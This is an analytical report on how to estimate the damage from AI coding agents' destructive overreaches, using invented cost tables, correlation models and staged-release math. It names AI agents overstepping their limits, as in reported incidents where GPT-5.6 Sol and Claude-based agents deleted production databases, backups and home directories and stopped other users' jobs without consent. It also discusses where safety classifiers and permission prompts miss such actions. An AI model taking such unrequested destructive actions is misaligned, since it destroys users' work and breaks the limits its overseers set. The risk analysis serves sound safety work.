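A team can calculate the number of overreaches from volume and rate, but it also needs to know how much damage each one does, which tests predict poorly.

Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often wipe a database so that every run starts from the same state. This does no harm on a practice database, and developers may well run such tests every day without losing anything. But in July 2026, the software developer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in full-access mode, had deleted his entire production database, according to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot in which the agent explained that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

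### Severity as a spread

The hypothetical agent overreached 3 times in testing, but nobody lost anything because the testers had made up the files. On a user's machine, the same deletion might remove a scratch file or years of client work. The damage a tester sees is therefore at best one sample from a wide range, and it may not be a representative one, since testers work in disposable folders where every loss is small.

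To find the average severity, s, the team can split overreaches by what they hit:

s = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + q₃L₃ + ...

Each q is the share of overreaches that hit one kind of target, and each L is the loss when they do. The table uses invented figures.

| What the agent deletes | Share of overreaches | Loss each time | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch files, or files the user can restore in seconds | 90% | $0.10 | $0.09 |
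| Files with a backup that takes ten minutes to restore | 9.9% | $5 | $0.50 |
| Years of work with no backup | 0.1% | $20,000 | $20.00 |

The deletion is trivial 99.9% of the time, but the other 0.1% accounts for 97% of the expected harm. If the agent overreaches this way 15,000 times a day, 15 people a day lose years of work, and the total harm is about $309,000 a day. A team that assumed $5 of harm per deletion would estimate $75,000 a day.

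The $20,000 is a guess, but the rare loss would still do more harm than all the ordinary deletions combined at any value above about $585.

The rare $500,000 losses in the earlier example raised a similar problem, but here the team can look for the condition that makes severe damage possible, which is an agent having access to valuable files with no backup. The team can learn how common that condition is without waiting for a disaster by recording whether each deletion in real use removed a whole folder, whether version control (software that keeps earlier copies of files) covered the contents, and whether the machine was disposable.

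Some safeguards already use this kind of information. Before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, Anthropic now shows its classifier whether there are any, because the command is harmless if there are none. The classifier also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination, because the same upload can be routine or a leak.

The amount of data deleted is a poor measure of the loss. One Codex user lost about 240 GB, including game textures and source code, according to a post in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user can probably download many textures again, but may be unable to replace even a few kilobytes of original code.

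Backups also help less if the agent can delete them. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The same request to the company's hosting provider also deleted the backups stored with the database. A survey that asked only whether customers had backups would have underestimated PocketOS's risk.

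The spread also affects which fix is best. A check that stopped only the deletions in the last row would prevent one in 1,000 overreaches but 97% of the harm. A team that tracked only the number of overreaches would see almost no improvement.

### When the rate and the severity rise together

The checks that stop overreaches also tend to limit the damage from those that get through, so each overreach may do the most damage in the sessions where overreaches are most common. Suppose a quarter of the invented agent's sessions run without checks. The agent overreaches in 0.45% of those sessions, at an average cost of $14, and in 0.05% of the sessions with checks, at an average cost of $2.

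Averaged over all sessions, the rate is 0.15% and the potential loss is $5, the same as in the original example. Multiplying these averages gives $75,000 a day. But the true figure is $165,000, because most overreaches happen where they cost the most. The general formula is:

average of (p × s) = (average p × average s) + covariance of p and s

The covariance is positive when sessions with a higher rate also have higher severity. The team can avoid the error by averaging severity over overreaches, which gives $11, instead of over sessions. It can't do this with tests alone, because they usually all run with the same settings.

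### How many sessions have a working check

Anthropic's figures from August 2026 give some idea of how exposed users of its Claude Code agent are. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which run directly on the computer. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some of these commands without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, so exposure can rise quickly without any change to the model.

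Users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex, 720 needed permission to go outside the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them. If a person had to review these requests instead, an agent that takes 40 actions per session would interrupt them about three times per session. Nearly all of those interruptions would be unnecessary, which helps explain why people turn the prompts off.

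Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention. The testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Adding a human reviewer to the automated check did very little, because testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes were independent of auto mode's, they should have caught about 16.

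However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. People might read a prompt more carefully on a machine that holds years of their work. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study doesn't establish how often users would refuse a command that threatened something they valued.

The commands in the study were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real overreach often looks like a reasonable step. In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real overreaches from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17%, or about 9 (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 30%). The test included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out overreaches that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly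 identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Suppose the invented agent attempts 15,000 overreaches a day. A quarter happen in sessions without checks, and the rest produce a prompt. If users refuse 13.6% of those prompts, about 13,500 overreaches go ahead. With an automated check on every session and a miss rate of 17%, the number falls to 2,550. Given the interval for the miss rate, it could be anywhere from 1,200 to 4,500, but even 4,500 is only a third of the number under manual approval.

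A stricter check would miss fewer overreaches but interrupt more harmless work. Auto mode's fast first filter, on its own, missed 6.6% of real overreaches and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on what the user could lose. If the invented agent's classifier reviewed all 40 actions in each session, removing the second stage would cause about 20,800 more wrongful blocks for each additional overreach stopped. If each block wasted a cent's worth of time, stopping one more overreach would cost about $208. That is far too much to protect a backed-up file, but very cheap to save years of work. A developer could therefore remove the second stage only for actions that might destroy something irreplaceable.

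Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, serious unrequested harm was also less common in auto mode (2.4% of sessions) than with manual approval (6.3%). The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. But these percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs across all use, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

Even the ratio could be misleading. The same gap would appear if both modes caused serious harm equally often but the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often for minor reasons. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The comparison is reasonable evidence that auto mode is no worse, but weak evidence that it halves the harm.

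Anthropic reported all these figures about its own product in an article explaining why it was making auto mode the default on several plans from 14 August. The share of sessions that run without checks may have fallen since then. If so, the same overreach now does less damage on average than it did in July, even with the same model.

### The forecast for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows why a forecast of how often an agent will misbehave isn't enough. In a June 2026 preview of the system card, OpenAI warned that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The full card came out with the model on 9 July. OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would rarely take severity-3 actions, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, but would take them more often than GPT-5.5.

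In one example from the card, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, simulated computers that run on shared hardware. When the agent couldn't find them under those names, it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. The same commands would have done almost no damage on an idle machine with nothing stored on it.

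Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the longest bar in the card's chart was 0.00251 and describes this as 1 in 400 coding tasks. But OpenAI graded only the final turn of each replayed task, so the figure is closer to 1 in 400 turns. A session with five such turns would have about a 1.2% chance of at least one incident. Mowshowitz reads the same bar as the rate of getting around restrictions and argues that it isn't low.

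Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* puts the rate of destructive actions alone at 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5, which makes Sol's rate 6.3 times as high. The card shows these rates only in a chart, so they are best treated as approximate. With rounding, the ratio could be from 5.3 to 7.8. Chance could matter even more. If OpenAI had replayed 50,000 turns (an invented figure), the rates would represent only about 10 cases for Sol and 1 or 2 for GPT-5.5.

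Vaughan also argues that a heavy user, whose agent might take thousands of actions a day, would almost inevitably see a destructive one within a working week. If 0.019% is the rate per action, as this argument assumes, 2,000 actions a day would give an 85% chance of at least one destructive action over five days. If it is the rate per turn and each turn contains eight actions, the chance falls to about 21%, which is still uncomfortably high.

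A separate test in the card showed a smaller decline. OpenAI planted a user's changes in the agent's workspace and checked whether the agent overwrote them while doing a task. Sol avoided overwriting them 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI no longer added the cautious prompting it had used with earlier models, which may explain part of the difference.

OpenAI again warned against treating its internal results as a direct measure of safety outside the company, and the warning applies to the severity of failures as well as their rate. OpenAI's engineers presumably keep most of their code in shared systems that save earlier versions, while a customer may have the only copy of their work on a laptop. Failures could therefore be less frequent outside the company but cause much greater losses on average.

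The card also advised users to supervise the agent's work, especially on long tasks. Mowshowitz objected that users increasingly don't, and that the whole point of an agent is that they don't have to. Anthropic's results with testers suggest he is right to doubt this safeguard.

### The deleted home directories

On 10 July, the day after the release, the technology investor Matt Shumer reported that the agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's personal files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent, which was reviewing the work during a cleanup task, ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Shumer stopped the command, but it had already deleted a lot of material.

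Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, explained the cause in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 July. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions, and found that they most commonly happened under these conditions:

- the user had turned on full-access mode
- Codex was running without its sandbox and without auto-review, the automated check on risky actions
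- the agent tried to change HOME, a setting that holds the location of the home directory, so that it would point to a temporary folder
- the agent then deleted the real home directory by mistake

Mistakenly deleting the home directory might look like a harmless bug in a disposable test environment, where the directory contains almost nothing, but it can wipe out years of work on an unprotected laptop. The reports of deleted home directories shared a cause, but Lemos lost his database for a different reason, so fixing the HOME mistake wouldn't have saved his data.

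Sottiaux said these deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, but the statement gives no rate. A handful of reports seems very few compared with the forecast. At a rate of 0.019%, Sol would have taken 1,900 destructive actions if a million people had each used it for ten turns.

This gap doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Safeguards may have stopped many of the actions, and many others may have affected files that were easy to restore. Some users may not have noticed or reported their losses. The rate may also have been lower outside OpenAI than inside. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to grade real sessions and record what each deletion destroyed.

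OpenAI first responded by changing the agent's standing instructions, steering users towards safer permission modes, and adding safeguards to the software around the model. According to Vaughan, a Codex update on 16 July also blocked more forms of the forced-delete command. He notes that a list of blocked forms can't cover every way of writing a destructive command, so it works best behind a sandbox.

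Sottiaux also promised a full post-mortem within days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. A further explanation came in August, but the available accounts of it are second-hand. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now checks the target of any deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI had closed a way for people to turn on full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told the agent not to reuse settings such as HOME and added safety training against destructive behaviour.

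The training probably reached Codex users later than the other fixes. On 6 August, OpenAI was still running the earlier versions of GPT-5.6 in Codex, so any protection before then had to come from the instructions and the surrounding software. To estimate the harm, a team would need to know how many people lost files and what share of sessions were in full-access mode, but neither account of the August explanation gives those figures.

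These problems aren't unique to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a very similar loss with an Anthropic model, which mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. Codex also kept overreaching after the fixes. In the November 2026 bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger put the cost of one incident with GPT-6 Sol at over $10,000. The account is unverified, but it shows how much damage an ordinary request can lead to.

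### What each view would have advised before release

Before 9 July, the team would have had the June warning, the simulated rates and some earlier complaints, but it wouldn't have known about the HOME mistake. One complaint, in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), was that GPT-5.4 had deleted files from a user's desktop and several projects in full-access mode on 7 March. Another user in the same discussion had asked GPT-5.4 to remove unnecessary files from one project and lost 700 GB, including "years of history".

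OpenAI's volume and users' losses aren't public, so suppose the invented agent's team had the same evidence. At 50 million turns a day, a rate of 0.019% means 9,500 destructive actions a day. If a quarter of them happen in sessions without checks, and checks stop all the others, 2,375 go ahead. If 1 in 100 of those destroys $5,000 worth of work with no backup, and the rest cost $5 each, the agent would cause about 24 large losses and about $131,000 in total harm a day.

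A team that ranked by expected harm would have started with a check on deletion commands. If the check took two days to build and prevented 80% of the harm, its score under Smith's rule would be about 52,000, compared with 20,000 for issue B (the damaged databases) and 7,500 for issue A (the stray deletions). But the team wouldn't have delayed the release to build it, because at the earlier value of 50 cents saved per session, a two-day delay would cost users $10 million, while two days of destructive actions would cost them about $261,000.

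OpenAI's preview came out at least nine days before the general release, so a two-day check could have been ready by then, assuming the engineers were free and the check was as simple as in the example. Still, a team with a public warning and a quick partial fix would have had little reason to wait for complaints.

A team that put the worst outcomes first wouldn't have needed the 0.019%, because the virtual machines and the March complaint already made permanent loss of someone's work credible. The team would have required a safeguard before release, such as a bin for deleted files, or withheld full-access mode until it had one. Withholding the mode would have been much less disruptive than withholding the model, because people who didn't use that mode could still have used it. However, the card also described an agent that used credentials without authorisation. A team with these priorities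 would have no clear way to decide which problem to fix first if both could ruin a customer.

The result would have been less obvious for a team with limits, because it depends on whether the limit applies to each flaw or to all flaws combined. Twenty-four losses a day is about 8,700 a year, just within the invented developer's limit of 10,000 losses between $1,000 and $100,000. But issue B already causes 7,300 losses a year in that range. If the limit applies to all flaws combined, the total of 16,000 is too high, and the team would have blocked the release until it had added the check. By preventing 80% of the new losses, the check would bring the total down to about 9,000.

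That leaves little room for error, and a quarter of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by more than a factor of two. The 1 in 100 chance of a large loss is even less certain than the rate. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, destructive actions would cause only about 870 large losses a year, and the combined total would be within the limit even without the check. If it were 1 in 20, they would cause about 43,000, and the check wouldn't be enough. Before release, measuring what users stood to lose would probably have helped this team more than running further trials.

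All three teams would have wanted the check, but they would have disagreed about what to do if it wasn't ready. Ranking by expected harm favours releasing without it, while the other two views favour at least withholding full-access mode.

People who turn on full access accept that the agent can reach all their files, but few would expect it to delete their home directory while cleaning up a temporary folder. OpenAI's Sottiaux said the system shouldn't behave this way even without its safeguards. Some users may never have chosen full access, since OpenAI later had to close a route to turning it on by accident.

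## When failures strike many users at once

Issue A, the stray deletions, causes an average of 15,000 overreaches a day. That average could come from 15,000 overreaches every day, or from seven days with none and an eighth with 120,000. Both patterns rank the same by average harm, but the second could be much worse for users.

Sessions of the same agent don't fail independently, because they run the same model under the same standing instructions, receive the same updates, and often use the same tools. If one session misunderstands a command, others given the same command will probably misunderstand it too. When one shared cause produces many failures, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

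Failures with a shared cause can also occur steadily instead of in a burst. If the cause is a tendency of the model, such as confusing two folders with similar names, users run into it at different times, whenever they have such folders. The home directories that GPT-5.6 deleted were probably an example. A burst needs a trigger that reaches many sessions at about the same time, such as a faulty update or a popular tool that changes what one of its commands does.

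### How correlation changes the daily count

Correlation doesn't change the expected number of overreaches, N × p, but it does change how far the count on a given day is likely to be from that average. If every pair of sessions on the same day has correlation r, then:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Each of the N sessions contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and its correlation with each of the other N − 1 sessions contributes r × p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect again, here applied to 10 million sessions rather than 20 runs of a scenario, so even a tiny correlation greatly increases the variance.

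The table shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for the invented agent.

| r | Chance that a session overreaches, given that another one did that day | Standard deviation of the daily count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | 122 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | about 3,900 |
| 0.01 | 1.15% | about 38,700 |

If the sessions are independent, nearly every day will have between 14,600 and 15,400 overreaches. At r = 0.01, the standard deviation is more than twice the average. Since a count can't fall below zero, most days must be fairly quiet and a few very bad. Seven clean days followed by one with 120,000 overreaches would have roughly this spread.

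The developer can learn very little about r from tests before release. In 2,000 trials, a correlation of 0.0001 raises the variance by only 20%, too little to notice. The developer may also run all the trials in one afternoon, under a single version of every tool. After release, it can estimate r from how much the overreach rate varies from day to day. It should use the rate rather than the count because the number of sessions also rises and falls over the week.

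### The beta-factor model

A nuclear plant relies on backup equipment, but a backup is useless if whatever disables the main system disables the backup too. Nuclear engineers account for this with a simple method called the beta-factor model, which assigns a fixed share of each component's failures, β, to causes that the components have in common.

Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start 1 time in 1,000. If they failed independently, both would fail 1 time in a million. If β is 10%, a common cause disables both pumps 1 time in 10,000, so a double failure is about 100 times as likely.

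PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains that the model assumes a common cause makes every component in the group fail. This assumption is reasonable for two pumps, but much less so for 10 million sessions. If β is 10% for the invented agent, common causes produce an average of 1,500 overreaches a day. Taken literally, the model implies that all 10 million sessions go wrong on the same day about once every 18 years.

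Engineers also use models that give separate probabilities for two, three or more components failing together. A developer could similarly ask how many sessions a typical trigger would reach. In every row of this table, common causes still produce an average of 1,500 overreaches a day.

| Share of the day's sessions that a trigger hits | Overreaches in one burst | Average time between bursts |
|---|---|---|
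| All | 10 million | 18 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1 million | 22 months |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 67 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 week |

β and the size of the burst are hard to choose. Nuclear engineers estimate their figures from decades of failure records at many plants, but a developer may have only a few incidents, all from models it has since replaced. The table is therefore more useful for planning than for forecasting. For example, a developer that can handle 10,000 extra failures in a day but not 100,000 can look for triggers that could cause a burst of the larger size.

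### When a burst does more harm than a trickle

If every overreach costs $5 no matter how many others happen that day, Issue A costs $75,000 a day on average in either pattern, so bursts don't affect the ranking. The order of fixes should change only if harm grows faster than the number of failures, which can happen when a burst overwhelms the people or systems that normally limit the damage.

Suppose the developer's support staff can help 20,000 users a day restore a file, at a cost of $5 each, and any other affected users must rebuild the file at a cost of $50 each. A steady 15,000 overreaches a day would still cost $75,000 a day. But if they instead all come on every eighth day, 120,000 at once, that day costs $5.1 million, or an average of about $640,000 a day. Under Smith's rule, issue A's score then rises from 7,500 to about 64,000, which puts it ahead of issue B, the damaged databases,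 at 20,000.

If harm grew with the square of the daily count, a correlation of r = 0.0001 would raise the average harm by only 7%, while r = 0.01 would multiply it by 7.7. A team can probably ignore mild correlation even when harm grows this steeply.

The best-known recent burst of failures came from ordinary security software. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet the outage grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024).

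Delta Air Lines shows how the harm grew. About 60% of its most critical systems ran on Windows, and its staff had to repair and reboot each affected one by hand, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. One of its crew-tracking tools then couldn't process the number of changes the shutdown had caused, according to CBS News. If the 8.5 million crashes had been spread evenly over a year, there would have been about 23,000 a day worldwide, and Delta could probably have dealt with its share without cancelling many flights.

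A burst of agent activity can also overwhelm people who never used the agent. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents visited millions of pages run by the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Wikimedia thinks this may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services. In the same year, OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to a German wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A single query or edit would have done very little harm, so someone grading these actions one at a time would have rated them all minor.

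A team that sets limits first may not prevent bursts, because a yearly limit allows them. The hypothetical developer tolerates 10 million small losses a year, so 120,000 every eighth day, or about 5.5 million a year, would be within its limit. A limit that averages one business closure a year would also allow 100 closures on a single day once a century. If the developer cares about bursts, it needs a separate daily limit on failures.

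### When users' agents share a resource

Agents can also make things worse for each other when their users share something limited, such as a road or a budget. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 agents running the same small GPT model a daily choice between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone used it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip.

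When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and might switch to that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the road the message hadn't named, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but very few did, even after 100 rounds.

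Groups of people who saw the same warning stayed close to an even split. Copies of Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction as copies of the GPT model, but they didn't all settle on one road. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one shared sentence can lead many copies of a model to the same choice, but not that it will do so for every model. The extra travel time in this game also grows with the square of the imbalance, so the harm grows faster than the number of failures.

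One remedy is to give the copies different inputs. In groups of 20, the average trip took 95 minutes when all the agents received the warning, and 65 minutes when only 5 received it and the other 15 saw the previous day's travel times. In another experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving each of nine agents a different number improved the group's results for two of the four models. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 tasks when the numbers differed, 6.00 with no number, and 5.12 when all nine had the same number. A developer could vary its agent's standing instructions for the same reason, but would then have to test every version.

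*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, each working for a different person, with a single coordinating agent that served everybody. It tested them in four settings where users had to share something. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while the team achieved 30% when its agents could message one another and 7% when they could not.

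Some agents also overreached by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this about 4 to 7 times per run, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did it. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't, so a developer that measured only the group's total output could end up rewarding the interference.

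These figures aren't deployment rates, because Paliskara and colleagues designed every scenario to make the users' requests conflict. Another model judged whether users had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. But the study shows a kind of overreach that the invented agent's 2,000 trials couldn't reveal, since each trial involved only one agent.

Conflicts like these can grow faster than agent use. Suppose eight people share a budget, and each independently has a 5% chance of using an agent. The chance that at least two agents will compete for the budget is then about 6%. If each person's chance of using an agent doubles to 10%, the chance of competition more than triples, to about 19%.

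Simple safeguards may help a lot. In a setting where teams of agents placed a shared order or booking, the agents often went ahead before reading each other's messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents then honoured the request they had previously ignored in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% without the check.

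### Whether switching suppliers would help

A company that worries about failures with a common cause might divide its work between agents from two suppliers. This would help less than expected if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often than others, by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies, so shared errors may not become less common as models improve.

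Researchers have already studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of this work concerns hiring, where an algorithm that rejects an applicant at one employer may reject them at every other. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some of this agreement is harmless, since good models should agree about who is unqualified.

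Kim and colleagues also cite a counter-argument by Peng and Garg. If all employers use the same algorithm, about the same number of people still get jobs, and those who receive several offers have more choice. Applicants could therefore be better off on average, even though the same people are rejected repeatedly. Correlation similarly changes how an agent's failures are distributed without changing their expected number.

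Two narrower studies also found shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

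None of these studies measured what agents do with files, so they are only indirect evidence about overreach. Overreach rates in the SNARE benchmark varied widely between combinations of model and product, so switching can change how often an agent overreaches. But users of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reported losing their home directories in very similar ways.

Shared errors matter most if the developer uses another supplier's model to check its agent. Suppose the checking model misses 10% of bad deletions overall, but 60% of those that the agent mistakenly thinks are safe (both figures are invented). A team that assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect 1,500 of the 15,000 daily overreaches to get past the checking model, but the real number would be 9,000.

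Using two suppliers is a better defence against bursts of failures than against a steady trickle. Two companies are very unlikely to release the same faulty update on the same day, so a customer who divides its sessions equally between them would halve the damage from either company's update. Using two suppliers doesn't help if the burst is triggered by a change in a tool that both agents use.

### Why a shared cause can be easier to fix

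When many failures share a cause, removing it helps every affected user. If 15,000 sessions go wrong because of one sentence in the agent's instructions, the developer can change that sentence for everyone at once, whereas no single correction would stop 15,000 people from deleting the wrong file for their own separate reasons. In the formula for harm prevented, fixing the shared cause has a large f (the share of harm that the fix removes) and takes very little engineering time, so it should rank high.

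Bursts are also easier to notice than trickles. The invented agent normally overreaches about 10 times a minute. On a day with 120,000 overreaches, it does so 83 times a minute. A developer that monitors real sessions could detect that increase almost immediately. If the developer removed the trigger after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did, the burst would cause about 6,500 overreaches instead of 120,000. If each overreach costs $5 and a burst happens every eight days, users would lose an average of about $4,000 a day, compared with $75,000 from a steady trickle.

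So a burst of failures isn't always worse than a trickle with the same initial average. It depends largely on how quickly the developer reacts. But removing the cause doesn't repair the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in just over an hour, but its customers took ten days to get about 99% of their computers back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Correcting an agent's instructions doesn't bring back deleted files, so the developer still needs something like the 30-day bin.

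### What a staged release catches

The developer can also limit a burst by giving each new version to a small share of users first. At 1% of traffic, the invented agent runs 100,000 sessions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will appear about once a day, so the chance of seeing at least one within three days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Users would suffer about 3 such failures in that time, compared with 300 if the developer had released the version to everyone.

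The table shows how long the trial at 1% would have to last for other failures.

| Failure | Share of sessions | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Issue A (stray deletions) | 0.15% | 29 minutes |
| The example above | 1 in 100,000 | 3 days |
| Issue B (damaged databases) | 2 in 1 million | 15 days |
| Issue C (a company closes) | 1 in 100 billion | 8,200 years |

These times assume that failures are independent and that the developer notices every one. If the developer relies on user reports and only a fifth of affected users report the failure, the three days become 15. A staged release is therefore good for finding common and moderately rare failures, but almost useless for finding the worst outcomes.

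It works much better against a fault that hits everyone who receives the update. Such a fault would harm at most 100,000 sessions on the first day instead of 10 million, and the developer would know about it within minutes.

### What a staged release misses

The CrowdStrike fault got past a staged release because it was dormant. In February 2024, the company released a version of its software with a feature that expected 21 pieces of input, but the code supplied only 20. CrowdStrike normally tried new software on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, before offering it to everyone. Nothing went wrong at first because early updates for the feature, including four in March and April, didn't check the 21st input. The July update was the first to make the software look for the missing input, which caused computers to crash.

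CrowdStrike released its software in stages, but not the smaller updates that defined what the software looked for. It has since started releasing those in stages too, with a waiting period after each stage. Doing so earlier would almost certainly have limited the damage in July, because the crashes began soon after the update arrived. An agent's developer could easily make the same mistake by testing a new model on 1% of traffic for weeks and then changing its standing instructions for all users in one afternoon.

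Staging can't control triggers that come from outside. If a popular tool changes how its delete command works, the change reaches every version of the agent at once, including versions that have run safely for months. A date can have the same effect. For example, the agent might misread file names at the start of a new year, which a three-day trial in November would not reveal.

A trial at 1% can also miss problems that arise only at scale. If the agent sends too many queries to a public website, the site will receive only a hundredth of the eventual load and may handle it easily. Agents are also much less likely to compete for a shared budget, unless the developer gives the new version to whole teams at once. If the trial users are volunteers, they may be more experienced than most customers and keep better backups.

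For these cases, the developer needs a safeguard based on the total count, whatever the cause. It could pause deletions outside the named folder whenever they exceed twice their normal hourly number across all users. If sessions were independent, chance alone would almost never double the usual count of about 625 overreaches an hour. The pause would interrupt some legitimate work, but it could stop a burst before anyone had found the trigger.
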